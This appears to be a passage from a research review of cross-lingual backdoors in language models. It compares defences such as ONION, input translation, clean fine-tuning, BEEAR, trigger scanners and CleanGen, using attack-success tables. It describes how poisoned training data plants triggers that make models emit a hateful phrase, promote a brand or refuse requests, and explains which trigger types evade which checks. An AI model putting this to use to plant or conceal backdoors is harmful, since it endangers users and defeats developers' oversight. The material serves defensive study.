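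None of these experiments used a very small language as the source. Thai and Hindi each have at least tens of millions of speakers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Malay–Javanese was only a stand-in for a pair with very little data. The results so far give more reason to worry about languages that a model knows well but its developers rarely check. For a developer who mainly reviews English, those could include Indonesian and Vietnamese, which were both effective sources in BLOOM when combined with a European language.

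Poor transfer also doesn't protect the people who speak the poisoned language. An attacker who wants to harm Thai speakers doesn't need the backdoor to work in English, and BLOOM learned it almost perfectly in Thai.

### Evidence from deployed models

None of the studies discussed here documents an attacker planting a cross-lingual backdoor in a deployed model. Researchers planted the backdoors themselves, in their own models or in private copies made through a fine-tuning service. The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because the experiments measured what poisoning could do and didn't search deployed models for signs of it.

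The closest public examples are harmless. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* mentions two openly released model families, Gaperon and Apertus, whose developers planted language-switching triggers during pretraining. Both teams disclosed the triggers so that others could study them. These models show that a publicly available model can contain a backdoor, but not that an outsider could get one past a developer's checks, or that it would spread to languages whose data the outsider hadn't poisoned.

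## Which defences work across languages?

CleanGen is the only tested defence that came close to stopping backdoors that cross languages, and it needs a second model that the defender can trust. Three others only modestly weakened the backdoor that He and colleagues trained into BLOOM using Spanish and Indonesian. Translating mixed-language inputs into one language stopped about two thirds of attacks that used a mixed-language trigger. Translation should also remove a language-identity trigger but leave a translated trigger intact.

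The table shows how often BLOOM produced the hateful phrase under each defence.

| Defence | What the defender needs | 12 languages | English | French | Portuguese | Russian | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.6% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 46.8% | 99.8% | 92.3% |
| ONION | The input | 51.9% | 73.5% | 51.3% | 96.3% | 46.8% | 99.7% | Not given |
| Clean fine-tuning | The weights | 53.9% | 74.8% | 93.8% | 82.8% | 37.2% | 96.7% | 58.8% |
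| BEEAR | The weights | 54.7% | 77.8% | 94.5% | 80.7% | 3.3% | 98.7% | 91.7% |
| CleanGen | The output probabilities and a clean model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In Spanish and Indonesian, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% under every defence except CleanGen. The average ASR under ONION covers only 11 languages, because the figure for Chinese is missing from the study. Across those 11 languages, the average ASR without a defence is 58.8%, so ONION lowered it by about 7 percentage points rather than the apparent 10 in the table.

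### Checking the training data

A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned examples before they do any harm. How easy this is depends on the trigger.

Mixed-language triggers should be the easiest to find, since counting mixed-language texts can expose them. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, all the clean examples were in a single language, so deleting every mixed text would have removed the poison and little else.

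A reviewer who sorts the examples by language would also notice the repeated answers used to plant a language-identity trigger. But in *BadLingual* the attacker owns the data, so the people at risk would probably never see the examples.

A translated trigger is harder to find because it can be an ordinary sentence in an otherwise normal request, but the planted answers may reveal it. In two of the attacks on BLOOM, Spanish and Indonesian requests led to English answers, so checking that each answer matches the language of its request would have flagged every poisoned example. The same check would have missed the brand name and the refusals in the user's own language. He and colleagues recommend human review of instruction data, though they acknowledge it is expensive.

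### Deleting unlikely words

To find words that look out of place, ONION uses a language model to measure the perplexity of the input, and then measures it again with each word left out in turn. The suspicion score for word $i$ is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ is its perplexity without that word. ONION deletes any word whose score is above a threshold. This suits a fixed trigger such as a rare, meaningless string, because the text reads more naturally without it.

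The translated trigger in the BLOOM experiments was a natural sentence made of common words, but ONION still clearly reduced the ASR in English and French. With the brand name as the planted behaviour, the ASR fell from 99.8% to 36.0% in English and to 45.2% in French. He and colleagues measured perplexity with a multilingual model, mGPT, but they don't explain why these two languages benefited most.

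Some of the results for individual languages are puzzling. On Russian inputs, ONION left the ASR unchanged at 46.8% for the hateful phrase and 32.0% for refusals in Russian, but reduced it from 82.3% to 64.0% for refusals in English. The filter works on the input alone, so it should have deleted the same words in all three tests.

On GPT-4o, ONION reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) for refusals from 99.5% to 89.3% after French poisoning and from 99.7% to 82.9% after Chinese poisoning. ONION was the only one of the four defences He and colleagues could try on this model, because OpenAI doesn't release the weights.

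Zheng and colleagues tested ONION on Llama 3 8B against several kinds of trigger. For triggers longer than a word, they deleted the whole sentence that raised perplexity the most. The table compares a fixed English sentence with their mixed-language trigger.

| Trigger | Defence | Sentiment | Review ratings | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | None | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
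| Fixed sentence | ONION | 4.5% | 38.5% | 45.5% |
| Fixed sentence | Clean fine-tuning | 75.0% | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| Mixed languages | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed languages | ONION | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Mixed languages | Clean fine-tuning | 100% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Mixed languages | TranslateDefense | 35.5% | 34.5% | 33.0% |

Deleting whole sentences worked fairly well against the fixed trigger sentence, so it might also work better than deleting words against a translated one. It had almost no effect on the mixed-language trigger, where no sentence is odd on its own.

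That failure is still surprising, because deleting a sentence can remove one of the three languages. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues changed the sequence of languages in triggered texts. Replacing one language reduced the ASR to 0% on all three tasks, and so did removing one and swapping two. These results suggest that Llama 3 wasn't reacting to just any mixture of languages, but they don't isolate the effect of order, because the study gives one figure for removal and swapping together.

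ONION may have failed because Zheng and colleagues also applied it to the training data. The model would then have learned the backdoor from texts that already lacked a sentence, and it could have reacted to the remaining sequence of languages. Their version also left one-sentence texts unchanged.

A language-identity trigger is even harder for ONION to detect, since no word in a German question is out of place. Wang and colleagues tested the filter on mBERT with German, French and Italian as triggers. The ASR stayed between 94.2% and 98.4% for news topics and between 86.7% and 94.3% for film reviews. The filter also reduced accuracy on English text by 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points.

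The Italian results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their trigger consistently withstands ONION better than earlier ones. On film reviews, the filter reduced the attack success rate by 12.4 percentage points for Italian and by 6.3 for BadNet, a backdoor with a fixed trigger.

### Translating the input

Translating every input into English removes triggers that depend on which languages a text contains. A sequence of Chinese, English and German disappears, and the model can no longer tell a German speaker from an English speaker by the language of the request. A translated trigger survives because it depends on meaning, which a good translation preserves. For example, a Chinese request that ends with the trigger sentence becomes an English request that ends with the same sentence in English.

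Translation could even increase exposure to this kind of backdoor. BLOOM produced the hateful phrase for 95.0% of triggered English requests but for no triggered German ones. If its developers had translated German requests into English, they might have exposed German speakers to a backdoor that didn't work in German.

Zheng and colleagues built TranslateDefense to counter mixed-language triggers. When a text contains several languages, it translates the whole text into one of them, chosen at random. They applied it before training and again at testing. It cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 33.0% and 35.5% and barely affected normal performance. Sentiment accuracy, for example, fell from 94.5% to 93.5%.

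About a third of the attacks still succeeded. Zheng and colleagues suggest that machine translation leaves traces in a text, such as unusual word choices, and that a model can learn these traces as a trigger. This is plausible because only the poisoned examples contained several languages, so only those went through the translator, and they apparently kept the attacker's answers. The model could therefore learn to connect translated text with those answers. Discarding mixed-language texts from the training data, or translating some clean texts too, might avoid the problem, but the study didn't test either.

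TranslateDefense would do nothing against a language-identity trigger, because it ignores texts written entirely in one language. For that case, Wang and colleagues suggest translating all inputs into English. They didn't test this, and it would fail if English were the trigger.

They also advise against using translation routinely. A model may have learned things in one language that it can't retrieve as well in another, and translation can lose culture-specific meanings. Some requests no longer make sense once translated. A Korean speaker who asks for corrections to an English draft needs both languages left intact, and someone learning German needs their mistakes preserved so the model can correct them. The developer would also have to translate the answers back, which could introduce more errors. These problems would mainly affect people who don't write in English, especially those whose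 languages translation systems handle badly.

Researchers have also planted backdoors in translation systems, so a developer who adds a translator to protect a chatbot has to check the translator for backdoors.

### Retraining the model

A developer with access to the weights can train the model further on clean data to try to make it forget the backdoor. He et al. did this with 6,000 new examples, 500 in each of the 12 languages. The attack success rate for the hateful phrase fell by about 20 percentage points in English and 34 in Chinese, but by only 3 in Vietnamese. For refusals in English, the average rate across all languages fell only from 74.7% to 71.4%.

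The effect is weak partly because the clean examples lack the trigger, so they never contradict the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues used clean examples that were each in a single language, so these lacked the mixed-language trigger too.

Clean fine-tuning should work better against a language-identity trigger, because clean examples in the trigger language contradict the planted behaviour. The developer doesn't need to know which language the attacker chose, as long as the clean data include every language the model supports. English data alone would probably do little. Nobody seems to have tried this defence on the models from *BadLingual*, but in an earlier experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 examples that directly opposed a planted behaviour greatly weakened it.

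BEEAR searches for a change to the model's hidden states that brings out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave properly despite that change. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger but must be able to describe the behaviour. The method also assumes that different triggered inputs shift the hidden states in a similar way. It was designed for backdoors that make a model unsafe, so it may not work as well on those that cause unjustified refusals.

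The averages below group the 12 languages by their role in the BLOOM experiments.

| Planted behaviour | Languages | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful phrase | Spanish and Indonesian (poisoned) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hateful phrase | Five others in BLOOM's pretraining | 96.4% | 81.4% | 88.7% |
| Hateful phrase | Five outside it | 11.5% | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Refusal in English | Spanish and Indonesian (poisoned) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 90.8% |
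| Refusal in English | Five others in BLOOM's pretraining | 99.6% | 96.9% | 82.0% |
| Refusal in English | Five outside it | 39.8% | 34.4% | 8.8% |

BEEAR had its greatest effect in the languages in which BLOOM was least proficient. For Russian requests, it cut English-language refusals from 82.3% to 1.8%, while in Spanish the model still refused 90.3% of triggered requests. A developer who tested the repaired model only in Russian would have concluded that the backdoor was gone, so tests need to cover many languages, especially any that may have been used for the poisoning.

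Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against an attack from another. A defence's success also depended on the model's architecture and earlier safety training. They used small models and didn't test defences across languages.

### Unlearning a known backdoor

A developer who knows a trigger can remove its effect fairly easily by inserting it into ordinary texts, leaving the normal continuation unchanged, and training the model on the result. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether this also removes backdoors that the developer doesn't know about.

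The researchers used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three uncommon words. The planted behaviours were switching to French or German, describing something positively or negatively, writing in upper or lower case, and giving one of two fixed sentences. They then removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the others.

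In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched to German also suppressed the one that switched to French. So did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Further training on text without triggers didn't have this effect, so the suppression wasn't just forgetting caused by more training. In Gaperon 8B, removing a lower-case backdoor that the researchers added after pretraining also weakened the language-switching backdoors from pretraining.

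Backdoors that produce fixed sentences remained almost fully active in Llama 3.1 8B after other kinds were removed. The hateful phrase in BLOOM is also a fixed sentence, so it might survive too. Refusals vary with the request and might be easier to remove, but the study didn't include any.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared how different removals changed the inside of the model. For texts containing trigger $b$, let $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in the output of component $\ell$ after removing backdoor $b$, and $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ the average change after removing a different backdoor $b'$. The distance between the two removals is

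$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_{b}^{(\ell)} \right|$$

When the distance was small, removing $b'$ usually suppressed $b$ too. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in Gaperon. But the formula requires texts that contain trigger $b$, so a developer can use it to explain why a known backdoor disappeared but not to check whether an unknown one has.

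Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, as a kind of vaccination, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoors as well. The main doubt is whether this would work on triggers unlike the planted ones. They point out that all their triggers looked alike, so the models may have learned to ignore any string of three odd words. In one extra test, they replaced the trigger for positive descriptions with a row of emoji. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one.

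The triggers appeared in English text, and French and German were only output languages, so the experiments did not test cross-lingual transfer. They also did not include translated triggers, or triggers that consisted of a language or a sequence of languages.

### Scanning a model for triggers

Testers can't try every phrase that might be a backdoor's trigger, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that a model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the trigger. Scanners therefore try to recover it from the model itself.

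One approach is to search for a string that makes the model misbehave. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes the search as

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m} \text{Maliciousness}\big(\mathcal{L}_\theta(m \oplus x)\big)$$

where $x$ is an ordinary prompt, $m$ is a string of tokens placed in front of it, and $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the model. The search also covers strings of different lengths.

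This assumes that the trigger is something an attacker adds to a prompt. A translated trigger meets that assumption in each language, and a scanner can detect the backdoor by finding any one version. A mixed-language trigger is a property of the whole text, so no single string captures it. An attacker who uses German itself as the trigger doesn't add anything to the prompt either. A scanner might by chance build a long German string that sets off the backdoor, but testing the model in each language would be much simpler.

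*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a search for both the trigger and the planted answer. The score is the share of harmless prompts that produce the recovered answer when the recovered trigger is present. The poisoned models in these tests used whole sentences as triggers and fixed sentences as answers. The hateful phrase is also a fixed answer, but a refusal tailored to each request leaves no fixed answer to recover.

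Another scanner, Trigger in the Haystack by Bullwinkel and colleagues, relies on models memorising some of their poisoned training examples. It prompts a model to reproduce such text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The same paper warns that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

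*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one was a question about a book title that wouldn't have triggered it. This tested the scanner's starting point, not the complete method, but it suggests that triggers without fixed wording may rarely appear in unprompted text. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also describes triggers based on general features of a text as difficult to detect.

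We found no tests of these scanners on backdoors that cross languages. A translated trigger might be harder to detect with a scanner that relies on memorised text, because the model has memorised the trigger only in the source language. Sampling in English could miss poisoned data that exists only in Spanish, so a scan would need to prompt the model in every language it supports.

### Comparing the output with a clean model

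CleanGen works while the model is writing. It compares the probability that the suspect model gives each token with the probability from a reference model:

$$s_t = \frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, including the request. If the score reaches a threshold, which was 20 in the BLOOM experiments, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model.

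This method relies only on a clean model giving the planted answer a low probability. It needs no assumption about the trigger, which explains why it worked in languages where the other defences failed. It reduced the average ASR to 0% for the hateful phrase and the brand name, 1.0% for refusals in English and 2.4% for refusals in the user's language. The highest remaining rate was 10.3%, for refusals of English requests.

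This defence should therefore also work against insults triggered by German or by a mixture of languages. It would be less effective against the *BadLingual* backdoor that always chooses option A, because a model without the backdoor may already give A a probability of 25% when no answer is clearly right, so the score could never exceed 4.

The reference model is the main weakness. He and colleagues used a nearly ideal one, trained from the same BLOOM model on a clean version of the same data. They argue that a developer who already had such a model would have little reason to train another on untrusted data. A smaller model trained on a limited set of trusted examples might be a more realistic reference, but they didn't test one.

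One test used a reference model that had its own backdoor. The suspect model produced the hateful phrase in response to the usual sentence, while the reference model had learned to refuse in English.

| Trigger in the reference model | Hateful phrase from the suspect model | Refusals from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence | 0.0% | 60.8% |
| A topic | 0.0% | 55.3% |

CleanGen replaced the suspect model's planted behaviour with the reference model's. When the trigger was a topic, users could therefore get refusals on a subject that would not have set off the original backdoor. If both models had learned the same backdoor from the same public dataset, their probabilities would be similar and CleanGen would be unlikely to intervene. Choosing a reference model from a different developer would not prevent this if both developers had used the same data.

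### Defences against the three cases

The first column covers transfer with a translated trigger, which is harder to filter than a fixed string. "Tested" means researchers measured the defence on that kind of backdoor, and "inferred" means the assessment is based on how the defence works.

| Defence | Transfer with a translated trigger | Mixed-language trigger | Language-identity trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
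| Checking languages and answers in the training data | Helps if the answers are in the wrong language (inferred) | Should find most poisoned texts (inferred) | Should reveal a repeated answer (inferred) |
| ONION | Small average reduction, mainly in English and French (tested) | Almost no effect (tested) | Small reduction in mBERT (tested) |
| Translating inputs | Should leave the trigger intact (inferred) | Cuts the ASR to about a third (tested) | Should work unless the trigger is the language translated into (inferred) |
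| Clean fine-tuning | Small average reduction (tested) | Reduces the ASR by 0 to 14 points (tested) | Should help if the data include the trigger language (inferred) |
| BEEAR | Works mainly in languages the model knows poorly (tested) | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
| Unlearning a known backdoor | Doubtful for fixed sentences, otherwise unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
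| Scanning for a trigger string | Could find one version of the trigger (inferred) | Likely to miss it (inferred) | Likely to miss it (inferred) |
| Testing the model in every language | Unlikely to find a secret sentence (inferred) | Unlikely without testing mixtures (inferred) | Likely to find it with varied questions (inferred) |
| CleanGen with a clean reference model | Nearly eliminates the planted behaviour (tested) | Should work if a clean model finds the answer unlikely (inferred) | Should stop insults but may miss wrong multiple-choice answers (inferred) |
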